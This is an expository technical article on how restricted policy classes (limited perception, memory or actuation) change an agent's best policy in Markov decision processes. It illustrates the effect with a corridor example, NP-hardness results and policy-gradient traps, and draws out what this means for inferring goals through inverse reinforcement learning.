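# How limits on an agent's available policies change its best behaviour, and what this means for inferring its goals

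## Policies, policy classes and inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent should act when its actions earn rewards and also change the situation it faces next. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, or an animal or person whose behaviour researchers are modelling. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the usual task is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which rewards it was pursuing.

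Standard versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent could have followed any policy, but real agents are more limited. A robot without a rear camera cannot make its behaviour depend on what is behind it, and a small neural network cannot represent every policy its designers might want. The best policy available to such an agent can differ from the best policy overall, so an observer who overlooks the limit may infer a goal the agent does not have.

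### The decision problem

Most of the theory rests on one model, the Markov decision process (MDP). Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, specify it by six items:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
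- a reward function $r(s, a)$, the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a start distribution $\mu$, the probability of beginning in each state.

"Markov" refers to the transitions: the next state depends on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A run of the process begins in a state drawn from $\mu$. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, receives the reward and moves on. Its return is the discounted sum of everything it collects. Chance enters through the transitions and perhaps through the policy too, so policies compete on their expected return:

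$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Agarwal and colleagues give a navigation example in which the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and 0 until then. A policy that takes $d$ steps has value $\gamma^d$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a three-step route has value $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and a five-step route $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$, so the best policy takes the shortest path even though the reward function has no term for speed.

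In the most general case a policy may consult the whole history of states, actions and rewards. A stationary Markov policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, depends only on the current state, not on the time or the past. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. "Memoryless" is the word for such policies in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes whose proofs also rely on a second way of describing a policy, by its expected visits (its occupancy measure):

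$$\nu^\pi(s, a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The quantity $\nu^\pi(s,a)$ measures how often the policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each pair's discounted visits by its reward and summing gives the expected return, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu^\pi(s,a)$. The formula separates the agent's behaviour from its goal, since the policy and the environment determine the visits and the reward function only weights them.

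Expected visits also explain why memory doesn't help an agent that sees the full state. For any history-dependent policy and fixed start distribution, a stationary Markov policy can choose each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's expected discounted visits to the state. Both policies then have the same expected discounted visits, and so the same return.

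### Why one policy can be best from every state

When there are finitely many states and actions, a stronger result holds. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy, including history-dependent and randomised ones, can achieve starting from $s$. Then a single deterministic stationary Markov policy achieves $V^*(s)$ from every state $s$. Agarwal and colleagues call this property "remarkable and convenient". It means that doing as well as possible from one starting state never requires doing worse from another.

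No such trade-off arises, and the reason lies in Bellman's optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \right\}.$$

In words, the most the agent can get from state $s$ is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the most it can get from wherever that action leads. The values $V^*(s')$ on the right are fixed numbers that do not depend on the agent's route to $s'$ or on the action it picks in $s$. So the agent can choose its action in each state separately, by maximising the expression in braces. A policy that does this in every state is "greedy" with respect to $V^*$.

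To see that the greedy policy achieves $V^*$, suppose that the agent follows it for one step and then receives $V^*$ of the state it has reached. By Bellman's equation, its total is $V^*$ of the state it started from. The same holds if the agent follows the policy for $k$ steps before receiving $V^*$ of the state it has reached. That value has weight $\gamma^k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, so in the limit the greedy policy achieves $V^*$ by itself.

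Choosing the action for each state separately also takes far less computation than searching through every policy. An MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has $4^{20}$ deterministic stationary policies, about 1.1 trillion. Once $V^*$ is known, finding a greedy policy takes on the order of $20^2 \times 4 = 1{,}600$ operations, according to the operation count in RL Theory.

The argument assumes that the agent can choose the maximising action in each state regardless of what it does in the others. The set of all stationary Markov policies allows this because it contains every combination of choices across states. If some combinations are excluded, the greedy policy may be one of them.

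### Policy classes and where their limits come from

A policy class is the set of policies that an agent can express. Researchers usually write it as a family indexed by parameters, $\Pi_\Theta = \{\pi_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$, where $\theta$ is a list of $d$ numbers such as the weights of a neural network, and $\Theta$ is the set of values that the list may take. Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli (2021), in *Policy space identification in configurable environments*, define the agent's goal inside such a family as

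$$\theta^{\text{Ag}} \in \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\pi_\theta).$$

The policy with these parameters is the best-in-class policy, meaning no other policy in the agent's class has a higher expected return. The unrestricted optimum is the best policy when every stationary Markov policy is available. If the agent's class is a subset of the stationary Markov policies, its best member cannot beat the unrestricted optimum, and matches it only if the class happens to contain an optimal policy. Metelli and colleagues state that their agent plays the best policy in its class but might be suboptimal among all stationary Markov policies.

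When the policy class is restricted, the best policy can depend on the start distribution $\mu$. Without restrictions, one policy is best from every state, so it is optimal for any $\mu$. A parametric family may contain no such policy, because one setting of the parameters may do best from some states and another from the rest. RL Theory's *From policy search to policy gradients* therefore sets the planner the easier goal of finding a policy that is nearly best from a chosen start distribution. "Best in class" always means best from a particular $\mu$, so two agents with identical rewards and limits can have different best policies because they start in different places.

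Metelli and colleagues name three things that keep an agent from expressing every policy: its perception, its actuation and its ability to map observations to actions.

Their own driving simulator gives an example of limited perception. The simulated driver has to reach the end of a road quickly without running off it. It can read its speed and up to four sensors that measure the distance to the road's edge at different angles. A driver without the sensor that points ahead and to the left must respond the same way whether the road is wide or narrow on that side, if its other readings are the same. This is called state aliasing, where two or more states look the same to the agent, so it must treat them alike.

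An agent's mapping determines which action it takes given what it senses. Suppose a heating controller has a thermometer and a clock, and can switch the boiler on and off, but can store only one temperature threshold. It has the information and the actions it needs to keep a house cooler at night, but it cannot do so because no single threshold can express "18 degrees by night, 21 by day". A neural network is limited in the same way when it is too small, or has the wrong structure, to represent the best rule.

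An actuation limit restricts what an agent can do without impairing its senses or reasoning. For example, the driver of a van with a speed limiter can see that the motorway is empty and knows that going faster would save time, but the van cannot go faster.

All three kinds of limit fit one mathematical form. Metelli and colleagues start from a large parametric family and suppose that the agent controls only some of the parameters, while the others stay at a fixed value, normally zero. In a policy that weights state features linearly, failing to observe a feature is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Removing a neuron from a network is equivalent to setting all its connections to zero. Metelli and colleagues use this form to build a statistical test for which parameters an agent controls. However, an agent may also leave a parameter it controls at zero because zero is the best value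 in its environment, so a zero alone doesn't show whether the agent controls that parameter.

A policy class can reflect real limits on an agent as well as a modelling choice. Metelli and colleagues point out that engineers in many industrial applications limit the class on purpose, to rule out unsafe behaviour. Restrictions also arise when nobody specifies a policy class. Many learning methods estimate the value of each action and then take the action with the highest estimate. If an approximating function supplies the estimates, the agent can follow only the policies that some setting of the function's parameters would produce.

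### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it for MDPs as the problem of extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". They suggested that a machine could acquire a skill by recovering the reward behind an expert's performance, and that a scientist could discover what a natural system is optimising. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formal version in which the observer has the expert's policy and an MDP without its reward function, and must find a reward function that makes the policy optimal.

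More than one reward function usually fits the observed behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. The observer can only hope to recover a feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions that would produce the observed policy.

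That set depends on how the observer supposes rewards turn into policies. This supposition is the behaviour model, and it is the relationship that an IRL algorithm has to invert, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, put it. Ng and Russell's model is exact optimality. The expert's policy $\pi_E$ is one that maximises expected return under the expert's reward $r_E$:

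$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi;\, r_E).$$

Here $\Pi$ stands for all stationary Markov policies. This is a strong assumption, and it lets the observer use Bellman's equation to infer the reward from the expert's policy. In Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward depends only on the state, so the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action gives the next state at least as high an expected value as any other action would. The observer gets one comparison for each state and each rejected action, and treats each comparison as a fact about the reward. This is valid only if the expert could have chosen differently in that state without changing the rest of its behaviour.

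People and animals make mistakes, and under exact optimality one clearly inferior action is enough to rule out a reward function. A common remedy is to model the expert by a Boltzmann policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, Q^*(s, a)\right).$$

The value $Q^*(s,a)$ is what the agent would get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The positive number $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. If two actions have values 5 and 4, the agent takes the better one with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$ when $\beta = 1$, and with probability $e^4/(e^4+1) \approx 0.98$ when $\beta = 0.25$. As $\beta$ approaches zero the agent becomes an exact optimiser, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes equally likely to choose either action. Lazzati and Metelli also discuss a related model,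 soft-optimality, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. The probabilities still depend exponentially on the actions' values, but those values now include the bonuses that the agent expects to collect later.

The Boltzmann model allows for only one kind of imperfect behaviour. Its errors are independent from state to state, errors that lose more value are rarer, and the action with the highest $Q^*$ is the most likely one in every state. $Q^*$ also assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards with every policy available. A best-in-class policy need not behave this way. An agent that has to treat two states alike may take the worse action in one of them every time, because the same action does well in the other.

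Suppose that the simulated driver with the missing sensor brakes before every left-hand bend, because it cannot tell sharp bends from gentle ones and running off the road is heavily penalised. An observer who can see the whole road sees it slow down for bends that it could have taken at full speed. If the observer assumes exact optimality, it has to explain the braking through the reward function, perhaps as a dislike of speed. With the Boltzmann model, the observer could treat one needless slowdown as a mistake, but braking at every gentle bend would push it back towards inferring a dislike of speed, or towards inferring a driver so noisy that its behaviour reveals little. Yet this driver wants to arrive quickly and is driving as well as it can. The observer therefore needs a way to infer the reward of an agent that did its best with a limited set of policies.

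## How a restricted class changes the best policy

When an agent's policy class is restricted, its best policy can be one that an unrestricted agent would have no reason to follow. A standard textbook example, a small corridor, shows how this happens and takes only a few lines of algebra to solve.

### A corridor where every state looks the same

The corridor has three states in a row, numbered 1 to 3, with a goal just beyond state 3. The agent starts in state 1 and can choose "right" or "left" at each step. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is minus the number of steps taken.

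In states 1 and 3 the actions do what their names suggest, except that "left" in state 1 leaves the agent where it is. State 2 reverses them, so "right" takes the agent back to state 1 and "left" takes it to state 3. An agent that can see which state it is in chooses "right", "left", "right" and reaches the goal in three steps. The best unrestricted policy therefore has a return of −3.

Now suppose the agent cannot tell the three states apart, which is the most extreme form of state aliasing. Its policy cannot depend on the state, so it is just the probability $p$ of playing right. Its policy class is the interval from 0 to 1.

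Let $N_i$ be the expected number of steps to the goal from state $i$. For $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the rules of the corridor give three equations:

$$N_1 = 1 + pN_2 + (1-p)N_1,$$
$$N_2 = 1 + pN_1 + (1-p)N_3,$$
$$N_3 = 1 + (1-p)N_2.$$

The first simplifies to $N_1 = N_2 + 1/p$, where $1/p$ is the average number of attempts the agent needs to get out of state 1. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives $p(1-p)N_2 = 3 - p$, and the rest follows:

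$$N_1 = \frac{2(2-p)}{p(1-p)}, \qquad N_2 = \frac{3-p}{p(1-p)}, \qquad N_3 = \frac{3}{p}.$$

The return from state 1 is $-N_1$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $p^2 - 4p + 2 = 0$, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is $p = 2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586$. The agent then takes $6 + 4\sqrt{2} \approx 11.66$ steps on average, nearly four times as many as an agent that can see. Choosing by a fair coin ($p = 0.5$) is almost as good, with an average of exactly 12 steps. The agent does far worse near the ends of the interval, averaging about 44 steps at $p = 0.95$ and 82 at $p = 0.05$.

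### Why randomising can help

The blind agent's class contains only two deterministic policies, and neither reaches the goal from state 1. If the agent always plays right, it moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever. If it always plays left, it never leaves state 1. If it plays right with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, it eventually reaches the goal.

An agent that sees the state never needs to randomise, because it can change the probability of an action in one state without changing the rest of its policy. As that probability increases, the return either always rises, always falls or stays the same, so a probability of 0 or 1 is at least as good as any value in between. The blind agent must use the same action probabilities in every state. Playing right more often helps it in states 1 and 3 but hurts it in state 2, and its best probability of playing right is between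 0 and 1.

The agent also has to toss its coin again at every step. If it tossed once at the start and then stuck to "always right" or "always left", it would never arrive. Choosing one of several policies at random at the start and keeping to it gives an expected return that is an average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best of them.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved a general version of this result in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent's observations may not reveal the state. A memoryless policy in a POMDP depends only on the current observation. Their example has two states that look the same to the agent and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the second state, while B gives $-R$ and leaves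 the agent where it is. In the second state, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that could tell the states apart would therefore alternate between the two actions.

| Policy | Discounted return | With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and always picks the paying action | $R/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 |
| Best deterministic memoryless policy, from the luckier state | $R - \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ | −8 |
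| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates A and B, from the unluckier state | $-R + \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ | 8 |

The deterministic agent receives a reward of $R$ once, moves to the other state and then loses $R$ at every step. Since $R$ can be any size, Singh and colleagues conclude that being unable to tell just two states apart can reduce an agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount, and that the best random policy can beat the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. The size of these gaps depends partly on the units of reward, because doubling all the rewards doubles every gap, but the ranking of the policies is the same for any positive $R$.

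Randomising does not help in every restricted class. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that can only mix a few given "base" policies, drawing one at each step. In its queue simulations, a policy decides which queue each server handles and is scored by the number of jobs in the system, so lower is better. With eight queues, the three base policies scored between 21.78 and 22.98, and the best mixture the researchers found scored 19.14. With four queues, the best mixture put all its weight on the best of five base policies, so mixing did not help.

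### The best policy depends on the start

The three formulas for the corridor reach their minima at different values of $p$. For an agent starting in state 2, the minimum satisfies $p^2 - 6p + 3 = 0$, which gives $p = 3 - \sqrt{6} \approx 0.551$. Starting in state 1 adds $1/p$ steps, which falls as $p$ rises, so an agent starting there should play right somewhat more often. An agent starting in state 3 should always play right.

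| Start | Best $p$ | Expected steps | Steps for an agent that sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.586 | 11.66 | 3 |
| State 2 | 0.551 | 9.90 | 2 |
| State 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each state equally likely | 0.613 | 8.88 | 2 |

For state 3, the formula $N_3 = 3/p$ holds only for $p$ below 1. At $p = 1$ the agent reaches the goal in one step, but as $p$ approaches 1 the formula approaches 3. The agent slips to the left with probability $1-p$, and after a slip it goes back and forth between states 1 and 2 for about $2/(1-p)$ steps before it escapes. As slips become rarer, each one therefore causes a proportionally longer delay, so they still add about two steps on average.

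A little uncertainty about the starting state can therefore change the best policy substantially. Suppose the agent starts in state 3 99% of the time and in state 1 otherwise. Always playing right would now make the average run infinitely long, because 1% of runs would never end. The best $p$ drops to about 0.925, and the average run takes about 3.5 steps.

Singh and colleagues proved that such conflicts can arise whenever states share an observation, so there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. They attribute this to the fact that changing the policy changes both the value of each state and how often the agent is in each of the states that look alike. The agent can therefore gain in one state by giving something up in another.

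To fix this, they judge policies by average reward per step over an endless run. If every state stays reachable under every policy, this average doesn't depend on where the run began. In the corridor, though, an endless run needs a rule for what happens after the agent reaches the goal. If the agent returns to state 1 each time, the policy that reaches the goal most often per step has $p \approx 0.586$, and if it returns to state 2, $p \approx 0.551$. The best policy therefore depends on the restart rule, as it previously depended on the start distribution. Average reward suits a task that repeats, but it offers little guidance about an agent that does the task only once.

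### Memory can replace perception

A blind agent that counts its steps can choose right, left, right from state 1 and reach the goal in three steps, as fast as an agent that sees everything. It knows where it started and its moves have predictable effects, so it can work out where it is from the count.

Less memory than that is enough. An agent that remembers only its last action can alternate between right and left, starting with right. It reaches the goal in three steps from state 1, in one from state 3, and in five from state 2, because from there it first goes back to state 1 and stays there for a step. If it is equally likely to start in any of the three states, it averages 3 steps, against 8.88 for the best blind agent without memory. Alternating also works in the example of Singh and colleagues, where the agent picks the wrong action at most once, then the right one every time.

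This is compatible with the result that memory never helps an agent that sees the full state. The stationary Markov policy that matches the step-counting agent's expected visits chooses right in state 1, left in state 2 and right in state 3. The blind agent's class does not include this policy.

*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), a survey, describes another small case where two states look alike but call for different actions, so the agent needs either memory or randomisation to do as well as possible. In the corridor, randomisation is much worse than memory, taking 11.66 steps instead of 3.

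With unlimited memory, an agent can track its belief, which is the probability of being in each state given all its past actions and observations. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a POMDP as equivalent to a fully observable MDP whose states are these beliefs. Bellman's method applies again in this larger problem because the agent can make a separate choice for each belief, but the method now has to handle infinitely many beliefs.

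*My Brain is Full* (2013) treats an agent with $k$ memory states as a memoryless agent in a bigger POMDP, where each state combines a state of the world with a state of the agent's memory. Limiting memory is therefore another way to restrict the policy class, and what is true of memoryless agents is also true of agents with limited memory.

### Why optimising state by state fails

Solving Bellman's optimality equation for the corridor gives optimal values of −3, −2 and −1. The greedy policy for these values plays right, left, right, which no value of $p$ can produce.

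Starting from a policy inside the class and improving it with policy iteration does not help. This standard algorithm computes the values of the current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action that looks best given those values. Applied to the blind agent with $p = 0.586$, it again recommends right, left, right. In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, DeWeese and Qu (2026) describe this as a general obstacle, since both solving Bellman's equation and taking the greedy step of policy iteration may give a policy outside the class.

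The best-in-class policy satisfies a weaker condition. Because $p$ applies in every state, raising it slightly brings gains in some states and losses in others. At the best $p$, these gains and losses sum to zero when weighted by the expected number of visits to each state. The values below are for the agent that starts in state 1 with $p = 0.586$.

| State | Expected visits | Steps saved by playing right once instead of left | Product |
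|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.83 | 1.71 | 9.95 |
| 2 | 4.12 | −6.54 | −26.94 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 9.95 | 16.99 |

The products sum to zero. In state 2 the agent moves right 59% of the time, even though each such move adds more than six steps on average. This is still the best available policy because the same $p$ applies in every state, and moving right gets the agent out of state 1 and from state 3 to the goal.

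The weights in this sum depend on $p$, so the agent cannot calculate them before choosing $p$. This is also why simple rules of thumb give the wrong probability of playing right. Right is the correct action in two of the three states, so matching the share of states gives two thirds. Matching the share of steps that the best blind agent spends in those two states gives about 0.65.

### How hard it is to find the best policy in a class

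One parameter is easy to optimise, but in larger problems the search can be intractable. The usual way to show this is to prove the problem NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists.

Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy in a POMDP is NP-hard. Kaelbling (1996) adds that even the best such policy can perform very badly. In her example of an agent looking for a printer, every such policy takes infinitely many steps on average. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the best random policy is also NP-hard, even for a "blind" agent. The agent in the corridor is blind too, but the agents in their paper may have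 many more actions.

Banijamali and colleagues' proof for mixtures of base policies shows where the difficulty comes from. They start with a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Finding the largest group of points in which no two are joined is NP-hard. They then construct an MDP with one base policy for each point. The agent first draws a base policy and goes to the matching point. It then draws again, using the same weights, and receives a penalty if the new point is the same as the first or joined to it.

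Three points lie in a line, with A joined to B and B joined to C. The agent draws a point twice and is penalised if it draws the same point both times or two points that are joined. If it puts all its weight on one point, the penalty is certain. If it weights all three equally, the probability of a penalty is 7/9. The best mixture puts half the weight on A and half on C, which are not joined, so the agent is penalised only if it draws the same point twice, which has probability 1/2. In any graph, the lowest possible probability is one divided by the size of the largest group of points with no two joined, so finding the best mixture would reveal the size of that group.

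An agent that could see where it was would go to A first, then choose C, and incur no loss. The problem becomes hard because the second draw must use the same weights as the first, just as the agent in the corridor must use the same $p$ in state 2 as in states 1 and 3. Banijamali and colleagues call their result "somewhat surprising" because the same optimisation takes only polynomial time when every policy is available. They also show that approximating the best mixture to arbitrary accuracy is NP-hard.

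The best random policy can also involve irrational numbers. The corridor's costs and transitions are all whole numbers, yet its best $p$ contains $\sqrt{2}$. In bigger problems the answer can involve many square roots, and even comparing two policies exactly may be difficult. Vlassis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a blind random policy can reach a given performance is at least as hard as deciding how a sum of square roots compares with a given number. Nobody knows whether solutions to that problem can always be checked quickly.

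*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports a similar result for deciding whether a policy can reach a target with at least a given probability. Even for memoryless policies, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

Restricting the class can make the search easier. In a POMDP, *limit-sure reachability* is the problem of deciding whether an agent can reach a target with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the agent has unlimited memory, no algorithm can solve this problem in every case. If its memory is fixed, the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but solvable. An agent with limited memory therefore can have an easier problem than one that sees as little but remembers everything, although its problem is harder than that of an agent that sees the full state.

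Some restricted classes are also easier to optimise over than the worst cases suggest. Banijamali and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for base policies whose expected visits overlap heavily. It combines the base policies' expected visits instead of their action probabilities, and finds a policy almost as good as the best mixture. The resulting policy need not be a mixture of the base policies. In a test with a single queue, the two base policies had losses of 831.91 and 777.36, and no mixture of them did better than 777.36, but combining their expected visits led to a policy with a loss of about 447. This result is useful to an engineer who wants a low-loss policy, but it is less informative about an agent confined to the mixtures, because such an agent could not follow the better policy.

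These are worst-case results, and many restricted problems are as easy as the corridor. Still, it can be a strong assumption that the agent plays the best policy in its class, because in some classes the agent would have to solve a problem that no known algorithm solves in reasonable time.

### When a restriction costs nothing

Theorists often assume realizability, meaning that the restricted class contains an optimal or nearly optimal policy. The restriction then reduces the agent's performance little or not at all. DeWeese and Qu note that this assumption fails in many applications, including those where different states produce the same observation or where each member of a team sees only its own situation.

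Whether the assumption holds depends on the environment and the goal as well as the agent. If state 2 of the corridor did not reverse the actions, a blind agent could always play right and reach the goal in three steps. In the actual corridor, blindness does not hurt an agent that starts in state 3. It also would not hurt an agent that started in state 1 and earned a reward for every step there, because always playing left would keep it in place.

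Being unable to tell states apart puts an agent at a disadvantage only if those states call for different actions. In an example that DeWeese and Qu use, the agent cannot distinguish between two states, left and right. The penalty is 1 for each step spent staying in the left state, 2 for switching states, and 0 for staying in the right state. With a discount factor of 0.8, staying on the left for ever gives a total discounted penalty of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, while moving to the right gives a penalty of 2 once and nothing afterwards. "Right" is the best action in both states, so an agent that always plays right does as well as one that can tell them apart. A learning agent may still fail to find this policy, because if it usually plays left, trying right once means a penalty for switching and then another for switching back.

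## Why a learning agent may miss the best policy in its class

Learning agents usually start with one policy and repeatedly make small changes that they estimate will help, rather than comparing whole policies. This process can stop well short of the best policy in the class. The agent's behaviour then reflects where its learning stopped, as well as its goals and the policies available to it.

### Following the gradient

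Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ a little at a time, in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. The policy gradient theorem, which dates from the 1990s, gives this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \sum_s \nu^{\pi_\theta}(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

Here $\nu^{\pi_\theta}(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$, and $Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. A state matters more if the agent visits it often, or if its actions differ greatly in value. The terms of this sum are the gains and losses that cancelled out at the blind agent's best $p$ in the corridor.

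While $Q^*$ measures an action's value if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, $Q^{\pi_\theta}$ measures its value if the agent then returns to its current policy, however bad that policy is. DeWeese and Qu therefore call the gradient "myopic".

Learning stops at a stationary point, where no small change within the class raises the return to first order. The best policy in the class is normally a stationary point, but some much worse policies are too.

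### A trap with two states

The earlier problem, in which the agent cannot tell the left state from the right, contains such a trap. Bhandari and Russo devised it in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). Changing state costs 2, staying left costs 1 and staying right costs nothing, with a discount factor of 0.8. DeWeese and Qu start the agent in the left state with probability 0.6, and its policy is a single probability $\theta$ of choosing "right".

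Always choosing left costs 5 from the left state and $2 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$ from the right state, an average of 5.4. Always choosing right costs 2 or nothing, an average of 1.2. For other values of $\theta$, the costs $C_L$ and $C_R$ from the two states satisfy

$$C_L = 1 + \theta + 0.8\,[(1-\theta)C_L + \theta C_R],$$
$$C_R = 2(1-\theta) + 0.8\,[(1-\theta)C_L + \theta C_R].$$

Solving these and averaging over the start distribution gives an expected cost of $5.4 + 7.8\theta - 12\theta^2$.

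| Probability of "right" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5.40 | 6.06 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.40 | 1.20 |

When an agent that always goes left begins to go right with a small probability $\theta$, its cost rises at a rate of 7.8 per unit of $\theta$. The agent does better than always going left only if it goes right more than 65% of the time. The cost peaks at $\theta = 0.325$, so a gradient method that starts below this value ends at "always left", and one that starts above it ends at "always right". Two agents with the same costs and the same policy class can therefore learn opposite behaviour because they started from different policies.

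The 7.8 follows from the policy gradient theorem. Under "always left", the agent makes 4.6 expected discounted visits to the left state and 0.4 to the right state. Choosing right once in the left state, and left from then on, adds 1.8 to the discounted cost. Choosing right once in the right state lowers it by 1.2, because it postpones the move to the left. Weighting these changes by the expected visits gives $4.6 \times 1.8 - 0.4 \times 1.2 = 7.8$.

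Going right is worthwhile only if the agent does it repeatedly. But when $\theta$ is tiny, the probability of choosing right twice is of order $\theta^2$, so the benefit of repeating it appears only in the $-12\theta^2$ term, which doesn't affect the slope at $\theta = 0$.

Changing where the agent starts does not remove the trap. The slope at "always left" is 9 if the agent always starts in the left state and 6 if it always starts in the right state, so it is positive for every start distribution. The trap also isn't caused by a lack of expressiveness, because the class contains "always right", the unrestricted optimum.

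### Why an unrestricted agent escapes

Suppose the agent can tell the two states apart, with a separate probability of going right in each, and again begins with "always left". Staying in the right state lowers its cost by 1.2, and it starts there 40% of the time, so it learns to stay. As it does so, the cost of being in the right state falls. Once the agent stays there with a probability above 0.75, moving right from the left state also lowers its cost. The agent therefore reaches the optimum through two changes, each of which lowers its cost at the time. The restricted agent cannot learn to stay in the right state without also moving right from the left state, where moving doesn't yet lower its cost.

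Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a general result for agents that can choose freely in every state:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\, G.$$

The loss is the gap between the current policy and the optimum. $G$, the largest first-order improvement available, is the sum over states of the gain from the best single change of action multiplied by the visits to that state. The distribution mismatch $D$ is the largest ratio, across states, of the share of discounted time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there. At "always left", $G = 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.48$ and $D = 0.88/0.4 = 2.2$, so the loss is at most $2.2 \times 0.48 / 0.2 = 5.28$. The actual loss is 4.2.

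If $D$ is finite, an unrestricted agent that can find no further improvement must be at the optimum. The theory therefore requires an exploratory start, meaning that the agent sometimes starts in every state that matters. Without one, $D$ can be infinite and even an unrestricted agent can get stuck. DeWeese and Qu describe seven squares in a row, with the agent always starting in square 4. The reward per step is 1 in square 1, 20 in square 7, and −3 in squares 5 and 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left and staying in square 1 returns 7.29, while going right and staying in square 7 returns 140.67. An agent that always goes left gets only 3.2 if it steps right once and turns back. It never visits squares 6 and 7, so it can't learn what to do there.

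Gradients can also be too small to use. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a long chain of states with four actions per state, where reward comes only at the far end. If the agent picks the action that leads there less than a quarter of the time in every state, then for a chain of 602 states their bounds put the gradient below $10^{-71}$ and the loss above 75. Following the gradient would barely change the agent's policy, even though that policy is far from optimal.

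### Closure under policy improvement

Some restricted classes are as safe for gradient methods as the unrestricted one. Bhandari and Russo's main condition for this is closure under policy improvement. For every policy $\pi$ in the class, the class must also contain a policy $\pi^+$ that takes a best action in every state, judged by the values of $\pi$:

$$\pi^+(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s.$$

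Bhandari and Russo prove that every stationary point is optimal if a step of policy iteration from any policy in the class leads to a policy $\pi^+$ that is also in the class. The result also requires that the initial state distribution is exploratory, the return is smooth in the parameters, and the single-step problem of choosing $\pi^+$ has no suboptimal stationary points. In the proof, $\pi^+$ improves on any suboptimal policy. If $\pi^+$ is in the class, moving slightly towards it raises the return, so the suboptimal policy is not a stationary point.

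For example, suppose a seller receives a random offer in each period and can accept it or wait. The seller can follow only threshold policies, which accept any offer above a level fixed for each set of market conditions. Given the value of waiting under one such policy, the best single-step response is to accept any offer worth more than waiting, which is also a threshold policy. Similarly, in linear-quadratic control, where the state evolves linearly and costs are quadratic, the best single-step response to a linear policy is also linear.

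The two-state class is not closed under policy iteration. When the agent always goes left, the next policy iteration step gives a policy that goes left in the left state and right in the right state, which no single $\theta$ can represent. The class contains the optimum, but this does not help, because policy iteration would leave the class on the way.

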